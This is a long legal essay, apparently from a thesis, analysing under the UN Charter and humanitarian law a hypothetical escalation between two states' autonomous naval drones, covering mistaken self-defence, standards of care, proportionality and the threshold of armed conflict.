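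The first premise follows from the text of Article 51, although states disagree about whether they may act shortly before an attack. The second premise is the weakest. The Court refused to treat the supply of weapons as an armed attack, but it was discussing weapons that one state gives to rebels in another, who then decide how to use them. State B's own navy operated its drones, so their use is much closer to the Court's first example of an armed attack, which is action by regular armed forces.

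Leys anticipates this reply in a footnote. He says that the Court's definition concerns how much force amounts to an armed attack as well as who is behind it, and that his argument relies on the amount. But this seems to count against his argument. A missile sinks the same vessel whether or not a sailor ordered the launch, so the amount of force does not depend on whether a human is involved.

He also relies on the Court's decisions about mines, which he says repeatedly suggest that using mines falls short of an armed attack. The decisions do not quite establish that. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court expressly left open whether mining one warship could be enough. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), it rejected Britain's claim that self-protection justified sweeping Albanian waters for mines after the loss of British ships. That ruling concerned the minesweeping and did not settle whether laying the mines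 had been an armed attack.

The third premise is sound but doesn't help the argument much. Leys is right that it would be awkward to regulate these systems as weapons under humanitarian law and then treat them as soldiers under the Charter. But a torpedo is also a weapon, and when a navy fires one, lawyers examine what the navy did with it.

State B gave no specific order to shoot down the other state's aircraft, but its standing instruction was a more general kind of order. If the lack of a specific order kept an act from counting as an armed attack, a government could deprive its victims of the right of self-defence by giving its weapons vaguer instructions. A court is unlikely to accept this.

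Leys suggests that a court could reinterpret the distinction between fighters and weapons as one about the level of damage. This would be a small change because the Nicaragua judgment already refers to scale and effects. Leys also suggests that a court could instead treat minor attacks by autonomous weapons like small border clashes. A state may owe compensation for such clashes, but the victim has no right to fight back.

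He cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005) for the second option. Small Eritrean and Ethiopian patrols clashed near Badme from 6 May 1998, and Eritrea said eight of its soldiers were killed. On 12 May Eritrea attacked with at least two brigades, supported by tanks and artillery, and later claimed self-defence. The Commission held that localised encounters between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if soldiers die in them. Eritrea's invasion therefore breached Article 2(4).

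The two governments disagreed about where the first clashes happened and how many troops took part, but the Commission did not have to resolve this, because on either account the incidents were too minor to be an armed attack. A similar rule would be useful after a clash between drones, when the order of events may be impossible to reconstruct. Leys thinks it could also dampen escalation, because it would take away a government's legal excuse for turning a skirmish between machines into a war.

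The award is weak support for such a rule. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission made its point about border encounters in one sentence and cited no authority, and Leys notes that the legal scholar Christine Gray has criticised the decision. The Commission also did not decide that either state owed compensation for the early clashes, so Leys goes further than the ruling when he combines liability with no right of self-defence. A rival could also exploit the rule by keeping each attack small. *Oil Platforms* partly answers this objection, because the Court considered whether the incidents amounted to an armed attack when "taken cumulatively", although it found that they did not.

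### Attacks on craft without crews

Damage to property can be a use of force, so sinking a drone can be one. It is less certain whether sinking a drone can also meet the higher threshold of an armed attack. Leys observes that states deploy these machines partly because losing them is less serious than losing people, which suggests that the law should treat the loss as less serious too. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual assumes that an attack on "property or persons" may qualify, but Leys finds no explanation for this. He suspects that the assumption comes from humanitarian law, under which military equipment is a lawful target once a war has begun, but that does not mean that destroying equipment is enough to justify starting a war.

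Leys discusses Heather Roff's argument that a state defending only its machines must rely on the damage to its property, and that American domestic law forbids lethal force in defence of property. He replies that domestic criminal law is a poor guide to armed conflict, but leaves the wider question open.

Under the Nicaragua test, an armed attack need not cause deaths, and the Claims Commission's ruling means that deaths are not always sufficient. The size of the loss therefore probably matters most. Sinking one small survey drone looks like a frontier incident, but destroying a large armed fleet would remove a significant part of a state's naval power. It would be strange if the victim then had fewer rights than after the mining of one crewed warship. State A lost every drone in the encounter, but the case does not specify their number or their value to its navy.

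### Warning shots, jamming and sonar

The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations states that warning shots are not a use of force. American maritime law enforcement officers may fire them to make a vessel stop when other signals have failed. If an act must have harmful effects to be a use of force, the handbook's position is correct for a shot that hits nothing. But Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, and a warning shot may be a prohibited threat if the threatened force would be unlawful. State A would have some difficulty showing that the force it threatened would have been lawful, because the other drones were outside its territorial sea, where it has no general right to order foreign naval craft away. The intent required for a threat is also easier to establish than an intent to attack, because State A's designers meant the shots to convey a warning.

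Jamming is harder to classify because it affects a sensor without breaking it. According to Buchan, a growing number of states accept that interference with computer systems can be force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Jamming does not seem comparable if the sonar works again as soon as the jamming stops. Buchan also thinks Article 2(4) excludes trivial uses of force, although Ruys and others disagree. If jamming caused a crewed submarine to hit a rock, the physical harm would be serious, and the dispute would be about causation.

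The approach and the sonar pulse are the easiest steps to rule out as uses of force. States do not treat even a military aircraft entering another country's airspace as a use of force in itself. In 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn an American U-2 spy flight over the Soviet Union as aggression. State A's drones were not in another state's territory when they used their sonar.

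| Step in the drones case | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State A's drones approach and use sonar | No | No |
| 2. State B's drones jam the sonar | Probably not, as it does no lasting damage | No |
| 3. State A's drones fire warning shots | Probably not, but possibly an unlawful threat of force | Very unlikely, as they hit nothing |
| 4. State B's drones sink State A's drones | Yes if effects or general intent are enough; no if hostile intent is required | Unsettled; depends mainly on the size of the loss and whether intent matters |

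If this classification is right, State B used force in response to something that was not an armed attack. Its remaining argument under Article 51 would be that the warning shots looked like one. A warning shot and a near miss are hard to tell apart, especially underwater.

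## Self-defence when the threat was misread

International law has not clearly settled whether State B can justify firing its missiles by saying that the warning shots looked like an attack. Self-defence also has conditions that apply even to a state that reads the situation correctly, and these affect how much a misreading matters.

### Necessity, immediacy and proportionality

These conditions come from customary law, since Article 51 does not list them. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out a version drafted by a group of legal experts. The manual is not binding, but it relies mainly on treaties, judgments and government statements.

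Necessity means a state may use force only when other means would not stop the attack, and only for as long as that remains true. Force against an attack that is already over is retaliation, which is unlawful. In the Nicaragua case, the American operations failed the necessity test because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive.

Immediacy means a state must respond within a reasonable time. There is no fixed deadline, and a state does not lose its right to self-defence by negotiating first or by taking time to assemble its forces while the attack continues.

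Proportionality limits a state's force to what it needs to stop the attack. The response need not match the attack in size or kind, so a state may answer a missile with a cyber operation. But in 2005 the International Court of Justice said that Uganda's capture of Congolese airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from its border did not seem proportionate to a series of cross-border raids.

In the drones case, State B's missile fire easily meets the immediacy requirement, because the drones fired at once. Necessity is harder to show, since an uncrewed craft in open water could perhaps have moved away. If State A struck State B a week later, the strike would look like retaliation unless State A could show that more attacks were likely.

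Lawyers often trace necessity and proportionality to the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

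Writers now use Webster's formula mainly for anticipatory self-defence, which means striking before the other side does. Governments disagree about how early a state may act. Germany rejects strikes before an attack has begun, while Australia accepts them if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. A missile already in flight is an easier case, because the attack has begun even though nothing has been hit. State B can rely on this easier case because it claims that State A had already opened fire.

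The formula applies to the threat, regardless of how fast the defender can respond. A state whose drone can fire within a tenth of a second has no more right to use force than one whose crew needs a minute. If a response one minute later would have worked just as well, there was a moment for deliberation.

Armed forces turn these principles into simpler rules of engagement, which commonly allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act (roughly, an attack on it) or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Hostile intent here is a judgement about somebody else's behaviour, unlike the hostile intent that some writers require for a breach of Article 2(4). A sailor can judge intent from a vessel's course, its radio messages and the current political situation. State B's designers replaced that judgement with a single sign, a shot in the drones' direction.

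### The case for strict liability

In *The Downing of Flight PS752*, Sen and Ahmad list three possible rules for a state that uses force in mistaken self-defence. The first excuses any honest mistake, and the second excuses only a mistake that is both honest and reasonable. The third is strict liability, under which the state breaches the ban on force whenever there was no real attack, however careful it was.

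The text of Article 51 supports strict liability, because it preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and an imagined attack has not occurred. Leys reaches the same result from the Nicaragua judgment, which requires force in self-defence to be a necessary response to the armed attack, and no such response can be necessary if there was no attack. He also relies on a 1991 article by David Linnan, who found very little precedent or scholarship in favour of a defence of mistake.

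Two more arguments against excusing a mistaken use of force come from the law of state responsibility. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) attributes both to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic. First, the International Law Commission's articles list six circumstances that excuse a breach, and mistake is not one of them. Second, the commission says that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state takes to make a wrongdoer comply. It would be odd to hold a state liable for mistakenly suspending a treaty but not for mistakenly sinking a ship.

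None of these arguments is conclusive. Most states accept some right to act before an attack lands, so they do not read "occurs" literally, and a state that acts early has to rely on a prediction. The six excuses matter only once a state has broken a rule, and a reasonable belief that it faced an attack might mean that it never broke the rule on force. A state considering countermeasures can usually check its facts first, but a ship's captain with an aircraft approaching may not be able to.

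The International Court of Justice came closest to the issue in *Oil Platforms*, where it said that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". Leys, Sen and Ahmad all treat this as strong evidence for an objective test. But the United States had not mistaken the platforms for attackers. The platforms were commercial installations (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*), and the navy had planned both attacks. The Court's refusal to defer to a government about its choice of targets does not settle how the law of self-defence applies when a crew misreads a radar screen.

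In an older precedent, the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, believing they were Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found the firing unjustifiable. Sen and Ahmad read this as strict liability because, in their account, the commission did not find the Russian commander negligent. But the inquiry predates the UN Charter by four decades, and "unjustifiable" could also mean that the Russians' belief was unreasonable.

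### The case for excusing reasonable mistakes

Milanovic sets out the arguments for strict liability but does not fully accept them. He tentatively suggests that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state, but only for on-the-spot reactions in the conditions that Webster described. He limits the suggestion in this way because people who have seconds to decide will sometimes be wrong, and a rule that makes no allowance for this would require them either never to make a mistake or to wait until they were attacked.

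Rule 71 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition also makes self-defence depend on a "reasonable determination" that an armed attack has occurred or is about to. Its experts would judge that determination on the information available at the time and ignore what came to light later. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, said something similar in 2017 about imminent attacks. However, *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, an online guide from CCDCOE, the NATO centre behind the Tallinn Manual, notes that acts done by mistake or involuntarily may be unlawful uses of force.

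Human rights law goes further by also examining how the authorities planned and controlled the use of force. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, because they believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief, held for good reasons, that turns out to be wrong, so it did not fault the soldiers. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of failures in how the authorities planned and controlled the operation.

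Regojo Montero proposes a compromise in which a reasonable mistake leaves the state responsible but reduces what it must pay. This would protect victims better than excusing the state entirely. But it is mostly a proposal for what the law should be, and even a state that had taken every precaution would have to accept that it had used force illegally.

### What states said after Flight 655

The best-known test of these positions is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down on 3 July 1988 while fighting small Iranian gunboats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*, the captain believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack. The ship's radars had recorded the aircraft climbing in a commercial air corridor, but the crew gave him the wrong information.

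The United States called shooting down the airliner a lawful act of self-defence. In the Security Council, Vice President George Bush also blamed Iran for letting it fly over a warship in battle (Los Angeles Times, *Jet Downing Was 'Terrible Tragedy,' Bush Tells U.N.*). Iran asked the Council to condemn the United States. On 20 July the Council instead adopted *Security Council resolution 616 (1988)*, which expressed deep distress and stressed the need for a full explanation of the facts.

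Milanovic finds some support in the debate for a defence of mistake, because the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to go along with the American position. Sen and Ahmad find the states' positions contradictory and see no settled custom in them. The evidence is hard to interpret. The British representative, for example, told the UN Security Council that it was "entirely appropriate" for naval forces protecting ships in the Gulf to exercise the right of self-defence, but stopped short of saying that the right covers a mistake. Britain also had its own warships in the Gulf, which could have made the same error.

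The United States later offered compensation *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting a legal duty. The American Journal of International Law (1989) published an official account of the offer under the heading "Denial of Liability". Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the Court ruled. States with similar disputes have an incentive to settle too, which is one reason there is still so little law on the subject.

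### What Flight 752 adds

On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting an American attack. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier, and Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. An air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards near Tehran's main airport misidentified a Ukrainian airliner as a threat less than two minutes after it took off. The unit fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

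Iran first suggested a mechanical fault and then admitted "human error". BESA Center (2020), an Israeli think tank, expected Iran to invoke Article 51 if the victims' states pursued it. But in the statement Crisis Group quotes, President Hassan Rouhani called the shooting a "disastrous mistake" and mentioned defence only to explain why the forces were on full alert.

A forensic team working for the Canadian government found no evidence that Iran had targeted the airliner deliberately, but it did find serious carelessness, as Regojo Montero recounts. Iran had left its airspace open while expecting an attack. The missile unit had not corrected a misalignment after moving, so its display showed aircraft coming from the wrong direction. Nine earlier flights had left the airport along similar paths that morning.

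These facts limit the case's value as a precedent. A mistake this careless would be unlawful under both strict liability and a reasonableness test, so criticism of Iran does not show which test states prefer. Flight 655 is a more useful case because the United States insisted that its crew had acted reasonably, but the other governments avoided the question.

Both cases also involved airliners, which have special protection. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, states agreed on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight but leaves their rights under the UN Charter intact. No equivalent rule protects naval drones, so states might be more forgiving of a state that mistakenly attacked one.

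### Deeks's standard of care

Deeks focuses on the standard of care, which is the effort a state must make to avoid being in breach when something goes wrong. Under strict liability, the state would be in breach regardless of its effort. Deeks tentatively prefers a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness, much like Milanovic's, and then works out what it would require of a state that lets machines resort to force.

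Such a state would train its system on enough good data and test it thoroughly, during development and in realistic conditions. It would bear in mind that its system may meet autonomous systems that other states are building. It would make sure the system used force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat, and would complete a legal review of the weapon.

Deeks then adds some checks that she expects to be more controversial. Before deployment, the state would require very high confidence in the system's performance, have its own experts try to hack it, and run it against an adversarial system of its own or an ally's. Governments might agree that a reasonable state would do all this. If they do not, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that includes the same checks. She borrows this standard from areas of international law in which states guard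 against a hazard before science has established how serious it is.

A court could apply the checks today if they are part of reasonableness; otherwise it would have to wait for states to accept a new rule. States have shown little sign of regarding the checks as a legal duty, so "abundance of caution" seems the more accurate label for now.

### The malfunction scenario

In Deeks's malfunction scenario, State A defends itself with a fleet of armed underwater drones. Two of State B's warships cross State A's territorial sea in innocent passage, the peaceful transit that the law of the sea allows foreign ships. The drones wrongly classify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing, excessive sensitivity or deployment in unsuitable waters, and the developers might never identify it.

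Under strict liability, State A has broken the law. Under objective reasonableness, Deeks thinks it may not have, provided it took reasonable precautions and the drones' error is equivalent to an honest and reasonable human mistake. State A would have to prove this, which answers one of Sen and Ahmad's arguments for strict liability, that a victim can hardly show the other side's belief was dishonest. A reasonable state would also deactivate the drones and test them again. Even if State A had broken no rule, it might owe compensation, although lawyers dispute this.

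Deeks thinks that State A would probably be in breach under the higher standard, because robust testing and a demand for very high confidence should have prevented the error. But such an error could still occur after robust testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone wrongly opens fire in no more than 1 encounter out of 10,000, a navy would need about 30,000 realistic and independent test encounters without an error. A fleet with exactly that error rate would still have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack in its first 10,000 encounters at sea.

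A sinking therefore does not prove that the testing was careless. If a court treated every failure as proof of carelessness, "abundance of caution" would amount to strict liability. To avoid this, the court would have to examine the testing records and decide whether the error rate that State A accepted was low enough, but no state has said what rate would be.

The scenario could produce a second mistake. Graham's manual treats an armed attack as deliberate, so a missile launched by a technical fault does not count as one, even if it causes injury. Having lost two crewed warships, State B would naturally assume that State A meant to sink them. If it struck back, it too would be defending itself against an armed attack that, under the manual's definition, had not happened. Deeks writes of another of her scenarios that a victim that believes the first state's explanation should conclude that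 force is unnecessary, so the first state needs to contact the victim at once and may have to share technical data.

### Deeks's verdict on the drones case

In the drones case, nothing malfunctioned. Deeks therefore asks whether either system was certain to break the law when working as its makers intended and, if not, whether each state acted reasonably in choosing how its drones would respond.

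She does not think that State A's warning shots were inherently unlawful. But she thinks State A may have acted unreasonably by treating jamming as a trigger, since jamming is not very threatening, and by letting the drones shoot before trying other warnings. She adds that firing warning shots at underwater drones may stop being reasonable if navies know that many states operate such drones and that the drones may not understand the shots.

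She finds State B harder to judge. Soldiers may respond to a hostile act, and an underwater shot in international waters could reasonably look like one. But no human life was at risk aboard State B's drones, so it is unclear whether a state may build a machine that fires back at anything that shoots near it.

She tentatively concludes that both states acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen that their drones might escalate an encounter in this way. She accepts that such an encounter might have been rare enough in 2015 to count as *force majeure*, but says that the growing use of underwater drones has made it foreseeable. She finds the case even easier under the higher standard, because navies meeting it would have tested their drones extensively against adversarial models and made them slower to respond to apparent threats from other drones.

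If State B's mistake was unreasonable, State B loses its excuse and has apparently breached Article 2(4). State A's carelessness may not breach any rule, because its warning shots probably were not a use of force, and a standard of care matters only when there is a rule to comply with. State A's conduct could still reduce any compensation it is owed, because, as Regojo Montero points out, the International Law Commission's articles take account of an injured state's contribution to its own loss.

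### Testing against a secret rival

The obvious objection to Deeks's conclusion is that neither navy could have tested its drones against the other's. Leys notes that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, and they have good military reasons not to. Deeks asks only for trials against a state's own or an ally's system, which may behave very differently from the enemy's.

Testing against every possible rival drone is not feasible. If a rival drone can encounter ten kinds of behaviour and has five possible responses to each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible designs. Differences in timing, sensors and the number of drones add more possibilities, and the rival may update its software the following month.

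Even without knowing State B's design, State A needed to ask what would happen if an unknown drone answered a warning shot with live fire. A sceptical officer would make that one of the first tests. State B could likewise have asked what its drones would do if someone fired a warning shot near them. A single trial against a crude opponent that shot back would have exposed the last two steps of the escalation.

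A navy can also make some promises about its drones that hold against any opponent, such as that they will always withdraw when jammed. Deeks's conclusion is therefore persuasive when escalation follows a few obvious steps. It would be less persuasive if the clash had depended on an odd combination of timing and sensor errors that no reasonable trial would have included, because escalation can be foreseeable in general without every route to it being foreseeable.

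### Whose belief a court would assess

A defence of honest and reasonable mistake requires a person who held the mistaken belief. After the *Vincennes* incident, investigators could ask the captain what he had believed, but in the drones case nobody held such a belief.

One option is to treat the software's classification as the state's belief. Leys doubts this can work. Investigators can ask a soldier whether she saw a gun, fired by accident or had faulty orders, but they can't yet get a full and comprehensible explanation of why a sophisticated AI system made a particular decision. He expects courts to turn to a purely objective test of whether an overwhelming threat really existed. A state claiming self-defence must prove its facts, so this test would give it a reason to build weapons that record as much as possible about each encounter. Leys makes an exception for people who act on a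 machine's advice.

Such recordings would help under any standard. The test that Leys predicts amounts to strict liability. Deeks's test is also objective, but it compares the state's conduct with that of a reasonable state. The difficulty of questioning a machine is a good reason to stop looking for its state of mind, but it does not by itself justify holding careful states liable for every error.

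Another option is to assess the people who developed or deployed the machine. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues, in the context of humanitarian law, that a state always remains responsible through the commander who authorises a weapon's deployment. It adds that machines able to rewrite their own rules of operation might count as agents of the state. Deeks's approach also assesses people, but includes designers and testers as well as commanders. In effect, the test becomes whether it was reasonable to think that the drones would recognise an attack, rather than whether it was reasonable to think that a particular vessel was attacking.

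The *McCann* judgment offers some support for that approach, because the judges excused the soldiers who fired but still found the state at fault for its planning. When an autonomous drone fires, a court can judge only the planning, because no soldier made the decision to shoot.

The case for an excuse is weaker when a state programs its response in advance. Milanovic proposed his excuse for people who had no time to deliberate, whereas State B's designers may have had years to run trials, consult lawyers and choose a less dangerous response, without being under attack. If the reason for forgiving mistakes is that people err under pressure, it hardly applies to an instruction that an engineer wrote without that pressure. A state could correctly reply that no amount of time makes a complex system perfect, but that argument supports lower compensation at least as well as it supports a full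 excuse. Strict liability therefore looks more attractive for machines than for frightened crews, although existing law does not clearly draw that distinction.

### Proportionality when only machines are at risk

Even if State A's shots had been a real attack, State B would have had to respond proportionately, and it is unclear how much force a state may use to save a machine.

According to Leys, Heather Roff argues that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never satisfy proportionality. Her test weighs the good of repelling one act of aggression against all the foreseeable harm of going to war, including harm from escalation. She argues that because machines cannot die, a government that fights with them has less reason to stop, so the fighting may last longer and spread further.

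Leys replies that this is a philosopher's test. He takes the legal test from the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein. It compares the force used in the attack with the force used in response, along with the casualties and damage on each side. Dinstein also finds no support in state practice for requiring a state to keep reassessing proportionality throughout a war.

Leys is probably right that Roff's version is not current law, but his own version is not the only alternative. Graham's manual limits force to what the defender needs to stop the attack, without comparing the two sides' force. It also permits force only for as long as other means would fail, which suggests that a defender has to keep checking whether they would. This necessity requirement leaves some room for Roff's worry about wars that nobody has a reason to end.

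The two legal tests can give different answers in the drones case. Under Dinstein's comparison, State B's response looks excessive if State A's shots did little damage, since State B destroyed every drone it faced. Under the manual's test, sinking them all might be proportionate if any surviving drone would have kept firing, but not if sinking one would have made the others withdraw.

Leys accepts one point from Roff, that proportionality may require an autonomous weapon to hold its fire, even if it will be destroyed, when an attack threatens only the weapon and returning fire would endanger people. This rule would not have protected anyone in Deeks's version of the case, because State B's drones sank uncrewed craft. If a crewed submarine had fired the warning shots, the drones would have needed to recognise that people were on board, and their instructions did not require them to check.

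## When humanitarian law applies and what it asks of the systems

Humanitarian law can apply to a clash that was too small to be an armed attack. Common Article 2 of the four Geneva Conventions applies them to any "armed conflict" between two or more states, even if one of them denies that it is at war. The Conventions do not define the term, and no central authority classifies clashes, so State A and State B would each have to decide whether the sinking of State A's drones had started an armed conflict.

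### How much fighting makes an armed conflict

The dominant answer to when humanitarian law begins to apply comes from Jean Pictet's 1952 commentary for the ICRC. Pictet wrote that any difference between two states that leads to the intervention of armed forces is an armed conflict, no matter how short it is or how few people die. Lawyers call this the "first shot" view. *Common Article 2 as a paradigmatically challenging threshold* (McLaughlin, 2016) gives the usual example, in which the Conventions apply in full as soon as one soldier crosses a border and captures an opponent.

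The ICRC still holds this view. Its 2024 paper on the definition of armed conflict adds that a one-sided strike is enough, and that destroying or disabling the other state's military assets counts as a hostile action. State B's missiles did this. It is less clear whether the earlier steps of the case started an armed conflict. According to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary*, the law is unsettled on whether a cyber operation that causes no damage or injury can start one. Jamming a sonar for a few minutes raises the same doubt. Warning shots are also hard to classify, because the side that fires them means to miss.

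The threshold is low so that people are protected early. *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing* (Askary and Hosseinnejad, 2026) quotes an example from the lawyer Pejic. If one state's forces capture another's soldiers during a dispute, those soldiers are entitled to prisoner-of-war status even if the two states are not fighting on a large scale.

The law that provides this protection also permits more killing. Outside armed conflict, soldiers may kill foreign soldiers only in self-defence. Once an armed conflict exists, McLaughlin points out, humanitarian law allows them to seek out and kill enemy combatants. Opinio Juris' *A Hypothetical About the Beginning of IAC* (2020) illustrates the difference with a strike that kills a general, family members and hotel guests. If the first shot starts a conflict and the strike satisfies distinction and proportionality,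 nobody has committed a war crime, and no national court may try the attackers for murder. If only a second shot starts a conflict, the same strike is an internationally wrongful act. Had State B's missiles sunk a crewed patrol boat, the legal status of the sailors' deaths would also have depended on which shot starts a conflict.

A committee of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, rejected the first-shot view in its *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010). For an armed conflict to exist, even between states, the report requires organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity. The committee noted that national forces often clash at disputed land and sea boundaries without their governments calling it armed conflict. The smallest engagement it found described as an armed conflict was a 30-hour battle between Argentina's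 army and organised militants. That battle is a poor guide to a clash between two navies because it took place inside one country, where even the ICRC requires intense fighting.

An exchange between drones that lasts a few minutes would almost certainly fail the committee's test. Askary and Hosseinnejad add that a one-sided strike could never pass it, however destructive, because the committee requires fighting between two sides. The committee tried to address this by suggesting that humanitarian law could apply to such a strike even without an armed conflict. Askary and Hosseinnejad find this confusing, since the main reason to ask whether an armed conflict exists is to learn whether that law applies.

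T.D. Gill takes a middle position in *Some Reflections on the Threshold for International Armed Conflict* (2022). Gill worries that the first-shot view lets minor incidents intensify more than necessary. Under Gill's proposal, the rules that protect people would apply from the first incident, but the full law of armed conflict would apply only once the fighting had reached a certain intensity or duration. Until then, forces could attack only the people and objects directly involved, only as far as these threatened death or serious injury, and only if nothing short of force would work. Each side would send captured soldiers home as soon as the incident was over.

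Gill's restrictions would change the result of the drones case. State B could not justify its missiles, because warning shots near uncrewed craft did not threaten to kill or injure anyone. State A could not respond by attacking State B's warships elsewhere. Askary and Hosseinnejad object that the scheme does little about a first strike, since there is no earlier act to measure it against, but the drones case did involve an earlier act. The scheme's main weakness is that the text of the Conventions does not divide the rules this way, so Gill is proposing how states should read them.

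Even on the first-shot view, the UN Charter continues to apply. McLaughlin describes the awkward position of a state that has suffered a small attack. A naval lawyer would have to explain to the fleet that although humanitarian law permits it to attack enemy combatants, the Charter still forbids the state to respond with force if the incident was not an armed attack.

### Whether an unwanted clash is a "mistake"

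In its 2024 paper, the ICRC says that force starts an armed conflict only if it is a hostile act, "not the result of a mistake or of an individual acting ultra vires" (beyond their authority). It gives the example of accidental fire between allies, which does not start an armed conflict between them. This exception could matter more here than the level of violence.

It is unclear whether this exception covers machines that work as programmed but fight against their governments' wishes. State B's drones were programmed to fire missiles at anything that shot in their direction. When something did, they hit it, which was not a mistake in the ordinary sense. The strike was also authorized, because the navy had built and deployed the drones to respond this way. If anyone made a mistake, it was the people ashore who had failed to foresee the encounter.

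Treating that failure as a "mistake" would make the exception very broad. A government that ordered a small strike and was surprised by the war that followed could also claim a mistake. A narrower reading, limited to wrong targets and accidental launches, fits better with the ICRC's position that classification depends on facts and that a state's motives are irrelevant. On this reading, the sinking of State A's drones started an armed conflict.

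But the narrow reading gives an odd result in Deeks's malfunction scenario, in which faulty drones sink two crewed warships. Many sailors might have died, but because the sinkings were plainly a mistake, they would not have started an armed conflict under this reading, while the loss of some uncrewed drones to properly working missiles would have started one.

*International and Non-International Armed Conflicts*, a text on the law governing nuclear operations, avoids this result by rejecting the exception. It raises three objections to the ICRC's 2016 commentary, which excludes mistaken and unauthorised acts that the state does not endorse. First, past wars may have begun with a mistake or an unauthorised act. Second, endorsement is an unworkable test when a state's regular forces have clearly acted ("Whose endorsement would be relevant?"). Third, it would be contradictory to hold a state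 responsible for its forces' unauthorised acts but ignore those acts when classifying the conflict.

The last objection is the weakest, because the ICRC notes that the International Court of Justice already accepts a looser test of a state's control over an armed group for classifying a conflict than for holding the state responsible. The objection about endorsement is much stronger, because State A would know within hours that its drones were gone but could not see whether anyone in State B's government had approved.

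Some later acts by State B would remove most of the doubt. If its defence minister learned of the sinking and ordered the drones to keep firing, the state would plainly have endorsed the fighting. Leaving the drones at sea with the same instructions would be almost as clear an endorsement, and so would a public claim of self-defence. This puts State B in a difficult position, because it needs that claim to justify the missiles under the Charter. Recalling the drones and apologising would suggest that State B did not endorse the fighting.

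None of this helps in the hours before anyone ashore knows what has happened. Suppose State A sends a crewed ship to look for its drones and State B's navy captures the crew that night. The sailors are prisoners of war if an armed conflict exists; otherwise, human rights law is their main protection. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence* argues that human rights law often protects people better than humanitarian law, especially on the use of force and detention. Under human rights law, State B could not shoot the sailors merely for belonging to State A's navy. But states disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to foreigners outside their territory, such as sailors captured at sea.

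Until the two governments have stated their positions, a cautious navy could apply whichever rule protects people more. It would give captured sailors the treatment due to prisoners of war, but would not attack the other side's forces on sight. This is close to what Gill proposes, and a navy can adopt it as policy before lawyers agree on the threshold.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

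Deeks does not discuss the threshold at which humanitarian law applies. She assumes that a state using force in self-defence must follow its targeting rules, and that both states had reviewed their weapons reasonably. On those assumptions, she finds that neither state broke the targeting rules. State A's warning shots hit nothing and could have hit only military objectives, and State B's missiles sank military objectives.

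Most of these rules govern "attacks", which Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. This is different from an "armed attack" in the Charter. Sonar and jamming are not acts of violence, so most of the rules do not apply to the first half of the drones case. The general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations still applies.

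The rule of distinction depends on what counts as a military objective. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target probably does not break the rule. Deeks finds a rough consensus on this, whereas mistaken self-defence is disputed. A few writers want strict liability for serious violations, but states have not accepted it.

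The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons can satisfy this rule most easily against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A warship's status is far more stable than that of a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed. The truck is a military objective only while they are using it, so its status could change between the weapon's activation and its strike. But the targets that can be attacked with the least risk to civilians include those whose loss a rival government would take most seriously. A drone that attacks only warships, in waters without civilian traffic, comes close to the ICRC's idea of acceptable use, yet it could start a war through an unplanned clash.

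Under the proportionality rule, only civilian harm counts against the military advantage of an attack. In the drones case, the expected civilian harm was zero, so State B could not have broken the rule by firing more missiles.

The ICRC counts indirect harm, however late or distant, if the attack causes it and the attacker could reasonably foresee it. This gives some support to the argument that State B should have counted the civilians who would die if the clash grew into a war. But that argument would let a state make attacks on its forces unlawful by threatening to bomb cities in return. The later harm would also depend on new decisions by people, who would have to assess their own attacks.

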